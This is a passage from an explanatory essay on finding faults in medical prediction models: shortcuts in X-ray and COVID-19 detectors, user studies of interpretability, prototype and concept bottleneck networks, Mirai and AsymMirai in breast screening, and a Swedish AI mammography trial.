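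Lengerich and colleagues found such patterns for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the pneumonia data, patients with more than 5 mg/dL were more likely to survive, although this level indicates advanced kidney failure. In newer intensive care records from a Boston hospital, the risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then fell. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. The curve for sodium was similar. Patients above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk than those at 145, the top of the healthy range, probably because doctors treated the extreme cases more aggressively. If a hospital used these predictions to decide who needs treatment, it could divert treatment from the patients who benefit most.

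Over the roughly three decades that the Boston records cover, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, but one at 80 remained. The sodium pattern persisted, and the creatinine pattern grew stronger as treatment improved, so newer data are not necessarily cleaner.

To find jumps automatically, Lengerich and colleagues replace each step in a curve with a straight slope and calculate

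T = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the slope.

The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the outcomes, so a large positive T means the patients' outcomes support a real jump. Repeating the calculation on resampled data shows how uncertain T is.

A real jump can still be hard to explain. Risk also rose suddenly below a systolic blood pressure of 80. Lengerich and colleagues take this as another sign of a treatment threshold, but a helpful treatment that began below 80 should have lowered the risk there. They accept that some jumps may come from sparse data, and that only new patient studies could show whether a threshold causes harm.

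The curves also depend on the method used to fit the GAM. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, compared several methods and found that they sometimes produced contradictory explanations of the same data. GAMs that used only a few inputs could miss patterns and be unfair to small groups. The researchers judged tree-based GAMs, such as EBMs, to be the most trustworthy. Caruana co-wrote this paper too, so much of the evidence that EBM curves can reveal faults in data comes from one circle of researchers.

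A large GAM may also have too many curves for anyone to check. The 2015 paper includes a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched boosting, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.784, but it had more than 4,000 terms. Instead of showing them all, Caruana and colleagues examined the six most important terms for each of three patients. An error in the remaining terms could easily go unnoticed.

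### Labels that measure something else

A label can be correct and still be a poor substitute for what people want to know. The pneumonia researchers wanted to know who needed a hospital bed, but their label recorded who died after treatment. In the readmission data, the label was supposed to indicate poor care or early discharge. Yet a patient who goes home and dies there gets the same label as one who recovers, because neither returns to the hospital. Caruana and colleagues mention such deaths as one reason old age raised the predicted risk of readmission so little.

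The 2026 kidney study has a similar weakness, because its label recorded whether surgeons had accepted a kidney, not whether the kidney would have worked.

Labels can also follow different rules in different places. Researchers who train models on X-rays often use software to extract the diagnosis from the radiologist's written report. In the data for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Part of the difference was real, because many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray. But the Mount Sinai software also counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The researchers knew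 this because they had made the labels themselves, but a user who received only the finished model could not have known.

### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from two hospitals to detect pneumonia. They then tested it on new X-rays from the same hospitals and on 3,807 from Indiana. Testing on data from another place is a form of external validation.

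| Test X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 came largely from telling the hospitals apart. About 92% of the positive X-rays were from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the negative ones were from the NIH. A model that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai X-ray as riskier than every NIH one would have an AUROC of about (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. The network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, so the combined score was the misleading one. The Indiana score is imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

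A further experiment showed that the shortcut could also make the network perform worse on X-rays from outside the two hospitals. When the researchers chose training X-rays so that 5% from each hospital were positive, the AUROC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the training X-rays from Mount Sinai and 0.1% of those from the NIH were positive, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

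The external test revealed the drop, but the researchers needed other methods to explain it. They trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Saliency maps, a kind of heatmap, highlighted the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. But the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions of the image, so removing the markers would not have been enough. The researchers also looked through the images and found that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from the wards and stored its X-rays with inverted colours. A hospital that trains a network only on its own X-rays can therefore have the same problem.

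### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector from similar data. The COVID-19-negative examples were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, some of which showed other chest diseases, and the positive examples were 408 images collected from publications and websites. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school, calls this worst-case confounding because all the positive cases come from one source and all the negative cases from another. A network can therefore succeed by recognising the source.

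DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second collection, whose X-rays all came from one region, but using a single region did not prevent the problem. The networks had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from that collection. On the first collection they scored between 0.70 and 0.76, losing about half of their advantage over chance, or slightly more.

A simpler model, a logistic regression on the same images, lost just as much accuracy on outside data. The researchers also checked whether different definitions of COVID-19 could explain the drop, since one collection relied on laboratory tests and the other mostly on published images. The drop remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

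To find the shortcuts, the researchers used saliency maps and a network trained to alter a negative X-ray until it resembled a positive one. Both methods highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image, as well as the lungs. To test the markers directly, the researchers replaced the marker in one positive X-ray with one from a negative image, which divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280. The predicted probability was still very high, so the prediction did not depend on the marker alone. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

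The faulty models probably harmed few patients. According to the Allen School, several hospitals installed at least one of them, but it is unclear whether they used it for diagnosis, and DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps and outside tests can miss

The COVID-19 study supports the case for explaining black-box models post hoc, since such methods identified the marker without an interpretable model. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar discovery, in which a heatmap showed that a COVID-19 detector relied on the letter "R" that marks a patient's right side.

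Some shortcuts are spread over the whole image, which makes them harder to recognise than a letter in the corner. Zhang, Griner and colleagues showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment, can serve as shortcuts. If a network relied on the sharpness of the lungs, a heatmap would highlight the lungs, which might falsely reassure the doctor. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* (2024) reports growing concern about this false confidence.

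*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) still describes high accuracy that hides a model's reliance on the wrong cues as a major concern in medical imaging. It cites newer methods that try to change what a network learns, for example by training it on records of where radiologists look.

External validation also misses any shortcut that works in both the training data and the external data. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if COVID-19 were more common in one sex in both collections, a network could gain accuracy in both by recognising the patient's sex. Zech and colleagues give an example that resembles the asthma case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It could pass a test at any hospital whose X-rays include treated patients, then miss a collapsed lung in someone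 who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

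## Whether people find errors by looking at a model

The case for interpretable models depends on people noticing the faults they can see. The pneumonia researchers noticed the asthma rule, but they missed the larger effect of chest pain. Whether people find a fault may depend on who is looking and for what. A developer checking a model before release can study it for weeks and test it on any case, while a doctor or judge using it sees one case at a time and has to decide quickly whether that prediction is wrong.

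### Pricing flats with a clear model

The best-known experiments test people who are using a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. In four experiments, participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat.

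The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Neither model accounted for flats with far more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model's estimate for this flat was about $640,000 higher than its estimate for a slightly larger one-bedroom flat with one bathroom.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those with a black box. The result was the same when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical US levels. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model.

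Seeing the weights helped people predict the two-input model's output. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. They would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked what was odd about the flat because the weights gave them too much information. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again did worse if they didn't see the message, but there was no significant difference among those who did.

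These results fit the explanation, although two weights are not much information. The weights may have drawn participants' attention away from the flat. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who understood the model guessed higher. The fourth experiment left out this step and the effect remained, so anchoring cannot fully explain it.

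The participants are poor stand-ins for experts auditing a model. They received a fixed fee of between $1 and $2.50, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model. An estate agent would probably have wondered about the three bathrooms without being prompted by a message in red. The researchers acted more like auditors. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed their test flat accordingly. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Being able to read the model therefore helped the researchers find a fault, even though it hindered the participants.

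### Experts with one case in front of them

Expertise does not reliably protect users from a model's mistakes. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts had a lower opinion of an algorithm's advice but made about as many errors as non-experts when that advice was wrong.

Explanations may add little even for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The study measured overall accuracy, so it does not show how often the maps helped surgeons catch a wrong prediction.

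A concept bottleneck model gives users more to check, because it first detects named features in an image and then bases its prediction on them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), each wrongly detected feature multiplied the odds that people would follow a correct prediction by 0.72. If 80% would follow it when every feature was right, about 74% would do so after one mistake and 67% after two. People who could correct the features showed almost no such drop. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people react to mistakes they can see, sometimes by rejecting a correct prediction.

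The person being scored may be better placed to check a single case. Glenn Rodríguez found the wrongly ticked box on his COMPAS form because he knew his own prison record and had a strong reason to read every line.

### Data scientists and planted faults

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing how a developer would check a model. The researchers gave 11 data scientists a table of census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and charts explaining the model. Six participants had a GAM, and five had a boosted-tree model with SHAP charts. The researchers had planted four faults in the data and asked a question about each affected input.

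| Planted fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |

Participants noticed a fault in 11 of 44 opportunities (25%), even though the questions told them where to look and any expression of confusion counted as noticing. They did much better on two broader problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. On average, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

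The false ages produced a spike at 38, much like the dip that Chen and colleagues found where average values had replaced missing lung measurements. One participant with a GAM saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant had a readable model but no reason to be suspicious. Harsha Nori and Rich Caruana, who co-wrote the study, helped develop the GAM software, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

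Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those given a GAM read the charts more accurately and with less effort than those given SHAP. Some participants saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model, and GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. But few people voiced a specific suspicion, and the rearranged charts did not significantly change ratings of whether the model was ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it as ready.

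In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP charts to explore data on the Titanic's passengers. Experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively, while novices let the charts guide them and were more likely to rely on them too much. Novices answered 81% of the test questions correctly and experts 74%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. The researchers planted no faults, so the study doesn't show which group would have found more.

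Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, in which clinicians search an EBM or a point score for planted faults. The manhole and pneumonia examples show that experts can find faults by reading a model, but they don't show what share of the faults experts find.

### Displays that hide bias and displays that reveal it

More detail can make people less critical. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass (*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*). It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted everyone would pass. They showed 83 lay people eight candidates and the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's grades and the results of similar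 candidates.

All of this information was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule. People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. In the group given the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups given more. Nobody worked out the complete rule. The experiment is evidence against giving people reassuring details about a model while hiding the model itself. It didn't test publishing a simple model, because the researchers never showed anyone the rule, which would have fitted in one sentence.

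In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested displays of biased loan models on 818 people without machine-learning expertise. Displays that showed how much each input counted helped people understand the models and recognise bias. The improvement in recognising bias was small but statistically clear. The better people understood the models, the less they trusted them, largely because they saw the bias.

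This is consistent with the experiments on flats. Anyone who sees race listed as a reason for refusing a loan can object without knowing anything else about the applicant, whereas people had to compare the weights with an unusual combination of facts about the overpriced flat to notice the problem.

### False cues that nobody suspects

Post hoc explanations are popular for debugging image models, and they helped to reveal the markers that COVID-19 detectors had relied on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations also work when the user has no particular cue in mind. For one task, estimating age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They counted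 a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it. This helps only a user who thinks to examine tagged images, because a map cannot highlight a missing tag. The maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the network did not use it, which could lead a user to reject a sound model. They were much less useful when the false cue was a blurred background.

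Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. The table shows the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible false cues.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
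| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only concept scores led people to reject the faulty model, and only when people had been given a warning. These scores measure how much a network depends on a feature that the user names, so someone has to think of the tag first. Even without a warning, though, saliency maps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. They made people more cautious, so the researchers' verdict that the methods were ineffective is slightly too harsh.

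A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown false cues. Research of this kind compares explanations of faulty and sound models. An auditor with only one model cannot make that comparison and may miss a difference that a researcher can measure.

### Auditing a model by questioning it

An auditor can also search for faults by running a model on invented cases. Liu and Yang (November 2026) tested this approach in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, using logistic regression, EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks. They made 24 copies and planted one fault in each. Some copies underestimated a subgroup's risk, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk. OpenAI's language model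 GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without access to its internals.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits, and a conventional program written for the purpose found all 24 faults. GPT-6 Astra's three misses were all on the same fault, in a logistic regression, so it did at least as well on the black boxes as on the interpretable models. A reversed effect is the kind of fault that asthma caused in the pneumonia models, so with current tools an auditor may be able to find such a fault by querying a model, without reading it.

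However, the planted faults were large. In the underestimated subgroups, the model would have estimated a risk of about 9% for a patient whose true risk was 21.5%. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for. Faults in real models may be harder to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested checks on software that answers questions from databases. The checks stopped between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 44% of the wrong answers the software actually produced.

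False alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17 problems for each model without a planted fault. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the researchers' test, mostly because the effect was real but small. About 15% described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The planted fault was nearly always first on the list, but an auditor who doesn't know whether a model has a serious fault still has to check the first item.

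Even when a model is described accurately, its patterns may not be true of patients. GPT-6 Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted faults, but only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. People reading an EBM also have difficulty telling whether a surprising curve is true of patients.

Access to a model's weights does not prevent false alarms. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) reports that a language model with this access named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks. But it also made four false claims, all naming the rule it guessed was most likely to fail when it had no weights to examine. In one case, its attempted repair made 1,181 correct decisions wrong.

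### Checks that need no readable model

Other checks work equally well on black boxes, and each finds different faults.

| Check | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on data from elsewhere | Shortcuts specific to one hospital | Misleading patterns found in every hospital |
| Removing one input at a time | A strong leak through one input | Leaks shared by several inputs, and faults affecting few people |
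| Checking when each input was recorded | Facts that staff added too late | Confounders and poor labels |
| Scanning the code | Test cases used in training or processing | Inputs that should not be in the data |
| Monitoring in use | Leaks, and changes in patients or treatment | Errors whose consequences nobody observes |

*Stop comparing spells* notes that the performance of widely used sepsis models has dropped worryingly in external validation. Testing a model on later patients from the same hospital is less demanding, and it cannot show whether the model relies on a routine peculiar to that hospital. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Prediction and Management of Stroke Rehabilitation* describes a model tested this way, which predicted whether patients would walk independently with an AUROC of 0.917 on 134 later patients.

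Removing an input and retraining the model shows how much the model's accuracy depends on that input. In the invented sepsis example, this would expose the leak through the antibiotic. But if the records listed the drug in two columns, by name and by code, removing only one would not change the accuracy. Removing inputs in pairs would solve this, but a model with 39 inputs has 741 pairs. The method would probably also miss the asthma fault, because removing asthma would barely affect overall accuracy. With images, researchers can cover parts of the picture instead. *Mask of Truth* points out that techniques for detecting shortcuts often target one type, which researchers must know about beforehand.

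Checking dates does not require a model. It would have caught the problem with the hospital billing codes, but not the one with asthma, which patients had before they arrived. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a tool that checks code for other leaks: overlap between training and test data, processing before the split, and repeated use of the test set. The tool does not judge whether an input makes medical sense.

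Monitoring compares predictions with what happens to real patients, so it can find faults that were present in all the old records, but it may find them only after people have been harmed. In the earlier invented example, asthmatics have an 8% risk of death in intensive care and a 25% risk at home. If a hospital sent 20 of them home, the model would predict between one and two deaths, and about five would occur. That would be strong evidence of a fault, since the chance of five or more deaths would be only about 2% if the model were right.

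Monitoring misses some errors because the decision prevents the outcome that would reveal them. If a judge detains a man because a model wrongly rates him as high risk, nobody can observe that he would have stayed out of trouble.

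## Images, signals and text

Neural networks perform best on raw data such as photographs, heart traces and doctors' letters. Point scores, small trees and GAMs need meaningful inputs, which raw data lacks. The choice is therefore usually between an ordinary black-box neural network and one built so that people can follow part of its calculation.

### Why rules about pixels fail

A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A rule such as "if pixel (120, 85) is dark, the picture shows a cat" would fail if the cat moved slightly or the lighting changed. A cat is recognisable from the arrangement of thousands of pixels, wherever it sits in the frame, and no short list of conditions on single pixels can describe such arrangements. Pictures also have little label noise, so the noise argument for expecting a simple model does not apply.

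Rudin and colleagues therefore want an image model to have intermediate steps that people can inspect. The model might compare parts of a picture with known examples or detect named features. They consider such a model partly interpretable, and for tabular data they generally prefer a fully interpretable one, whose whole calculation a person can understand.

### Prototype networks

Rudin's group built ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained it to identify 200 species of bird. It works in four steps:

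1. A conventional neural network turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each of the 49 patches with a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. ProtoPNet compares every patch with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of a real training picture, so people can look at that patch.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the most similar patch.
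4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

If d is the distance between a patch's numbers and a prototype's, the similarity score is

ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. In a picture of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match for a prototype of that species' head scored 3.95, while the best match for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.45. The squared distances were therefore about 0.02 and 0.31. In another picture, a bird's head scored 6.5 and its wing 4.4 against prototypes of a red-bellied woodpecker. With weights of 1, those two matches would give that species 10.9 points.

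Training needs only the name of the species in each picture, so nobody has to mark heads or wings. The training algorithm first adjusts the network so that patches lie close to prototypes of their own species and far from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from the same species and refits the weights. Rudin admits that this is harder than training an ordinary network.

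Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on top of six standard networks and compared each version with the original. The table shows the percentage of cropped bird pictures that each classified correctly.

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Original black box |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
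| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate with the two oldest networks and less accurate with the other four. Its accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower on average and 3.5 points lower at worst. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black box, but combining three black boxes would probably have raised their accuracy too. On uncropped pictures, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while the best network in Chen and colleagues' comparison reached 86.5%.

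Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that interpretable networks for images do not sacrifice accuracy. These results support the weaker claim that the loss is often small. *This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of 53 papers on prototype networks by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, still listed uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people rarely use these networks.

### What a similarity score means

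A bigger problem is that people may misunderstand the comparison. A score of 6.5 means that two lists of numbers are close together, but people can't tell from it whether the two patches share a colour, a shape or a texture. A birdwatcher who sees two red heads will probably assume that the colour mattered. Elhadri and colleagues cite a related model that gave near-maximum similarities of 0.96 to 0.99 to pairs of bird parts that may look quite different to people.

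The highlighted location can also mislead. A neural network calculates each patch's numbers from a much larger area of the picture, so a box around the bird's head does not prove that only the head affected the prediction. When researchers altered the background, they found cases where the explanation highlighted one region but the model relied on another.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, illustrated each prototype with several training patches to make the shared feature clearer. If all the patches are the same shade of blue, the viewer can guess that the shared feature is colour. Accuracy stayed comparable, but the viewer still has to guess which feature the patches share.

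Even so, prototypes can expose a shortcut. One network for classifying skin lesions learned a prototype of the coloured patches that appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. Anyone looking through its prototypes could see the mistake, whereas researchers had to use separate methods to look for the X-ray shortcuts described earlier. Other researchers have built software that lets people reject a misleading prototype and retrain the network, but rejecting a useful prototype can make the network less accurate.

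The technique is also less developed for medical images than for photographs of birds. Elhadri and colleagues report that prototypes often miss the medically relevant region, and that training the same network twice can produce different prototypes. Most of these networks work on small images, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels. Researchers rarely test the explanations with doctors doing real work.

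### Concept bottlenecks

The concept bottleneck models mentioned earlier give their intermediate steps names. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applies the idea to bird species and to X-rays of arthritic knees. One part of the network, g, scores features that people have chosen, such as bone spurs, and a second part, f, turns those scores into a prediction:

outcome = f(g(image)).

A hypothetical model grades a knee as 2 × bone spurs + 1 × narrowing of the joint. If the network scores bone spurs at 0.8 and narrowing at 0.3, the grade is 1.9. A radiologist who sees obvious narrowing can change the 0.3 to 1, which raises the grade to 2.6. ProtoPNet does not allow this kind of correction, because its similarity scores have no agreed correct value.

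*Concept Bottleneck Models* reports accuracy comparable to that of black boxes on both tasks. On the knee X-rays, one version trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. These models take extra work because someone has to label the features in the training images.

Correcting feature values by hand sometimes makes predictions worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces this to extra information hidden in the values. For example, the network might output 0.83 for "red wing" for one species and 0.80 for another, and the second part could learn to tell the species apart by that difference. The value then carries information that the label "red wing" doesn't describe. When a person changes the value to 1, that information is lost and the error can rise.

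Designers can test for this by deliberately entering wrong features. If the prediction hardly changes, the model must be getting its answer some other way. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares two designs this way. The design that gained more from correct features also lost more from wrong ones, which suggests that it relied more on the features.

A list of features can also omit something important. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes tests on pictures of robots in which the list omitted the shape of the feet. Three model designs could in principle have detected that shape from the picture, but none beat an ordinary network, even after perfect corrections to the listed features. Corrections usually helped when the lists were good, but could lower accuracy when software had written the list.

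People also have to make the corrections. In the experiment reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, the odds that a participant changed a feature were about five times as high when the network had made a mistake as when it had not. But the results imply that, among participants who made any corrections, a typical participant changed a feature in only about a third of the cases with a mistake.

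### Mirai and its simplified version

Black-box and interpretable models can be compared directly in mammography. Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Its developers trained it on screening mammograms from 56,786 patients. It has two complicated parts: one extracts features from the images, and the other, called a transformer, combines them.

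Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, partly explained how Mirai works. When they replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, Mirai always predicted a low risk, even if the images showed a lesion that needed attention. Its predictions therefore depend heavily on differences between the two breasts.

The researchers, who include Rudin, used this finding to build a simpler model, AsymMirai, which keeps the first part of Mirai's design and replaces the transformer with a subtraction. It compares the features of the left and right breasts at each location, finds the small window where they differ most, and averages the result over the two standard views. Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on the same patients.

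| Years ahead | Patients | AUROC, AsymMirai | AUROC, Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

AsymMirai loses about 15% of Mirai's advantage over chance at one year and 24% at five years. These differences are statistically significant, so Donnelly and colleagues are generous in describing the performance as similar. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's predictions.

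AsymMirai did much better, with a three-year AUROC of 0.92, among women for whom it highlighted the same tissue at successive screenings. But that group had only 183 women, and the researchers identified it after the main comparison, so a hospital could not rely on the figure without a new test.

The model loses some accuracy, but a radiologist can see which window produced the score. The box on the mammogram is part of the calculation, unlike a saliency map, which is added afterwards. In one false alarm, the box marked an asymmetry that arose because one image left out a breast implant. In another, staff had positioned the breast badly. A radiologist could discount both scores. Mirai rated the woman with the implant as low risk, but it rated the badly positioned case as higher risk than 84% of patients without showing why. Nobody has shown in a trial that radiologists who see the boxes make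 better decisions.

AsymMirai is only partly interpretable. The radiologist knows where the breasts differ but not what the network measured there, because the features come from the same kind of neural network as Mirai's. Like Mirai, the simpler model performed worse for African American women than for white women. Its three-year AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.73, respectively, while Mirai's were 0.69 and 0.77.

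The choice of test data mattered as much as the choice of model. An earlier test on the same hospital's records had included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors often order because they already suspect a problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed them, Mirai's five-year AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Results also vary between countries. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai's concordance index, which is similar to the AUROC but accounts for when cancers appear, was 0.76 to 0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found only 0.63 among Mexican women.

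### The Swedish screening trial

Mirai's figures come mostly from old records. A different kind of AI, which helps radiologists find cancers already present, has done well in a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women who joined the trial in 2021 and 2022. In one group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

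| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a substantial increase, which was its main aim. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

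The first row of the table can give too favourable an impression. It shows the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. Back-calculation gives about 6.4 cancers found at screening per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 1.4 more per 1,000, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier can still save a life, but these results do not include deaths.

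This is close to the evidence that Alex London wants before hospitals adopt a black box. It also partly answers the objection that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, because the trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and software. Radiologists could check any area the software marked, but when it wrongly rated a mammogram as low risk, only one radiologist read the image, which left less protection against the error.

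The results from Gommers and colleagues show that hospitals can safely use a well-tested black box in a screening programme like Sweden's. They don't show that hospitals need one, because the study did not test an interpretable model. A prototype network or an asymmetry model might have done as well or missed more cancers.

### Heart function from an electrocardiogram

A radiologist can look for the same tumour as the software, but doctors cannot reliably tell how strongly a heart pumps from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of its electrical activity. They normally need an ultrasound scan. In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported in *Nature Medicine* that a neural network could detect a weak heart from an ECG. They trained it on 44,959 patients who had been given both tests. On 52,870 other patients, it had an AUROC of 0.93, detected 86.3% of weak hearts and correctly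 ruled out a weak heart in 85.7% of the rest.

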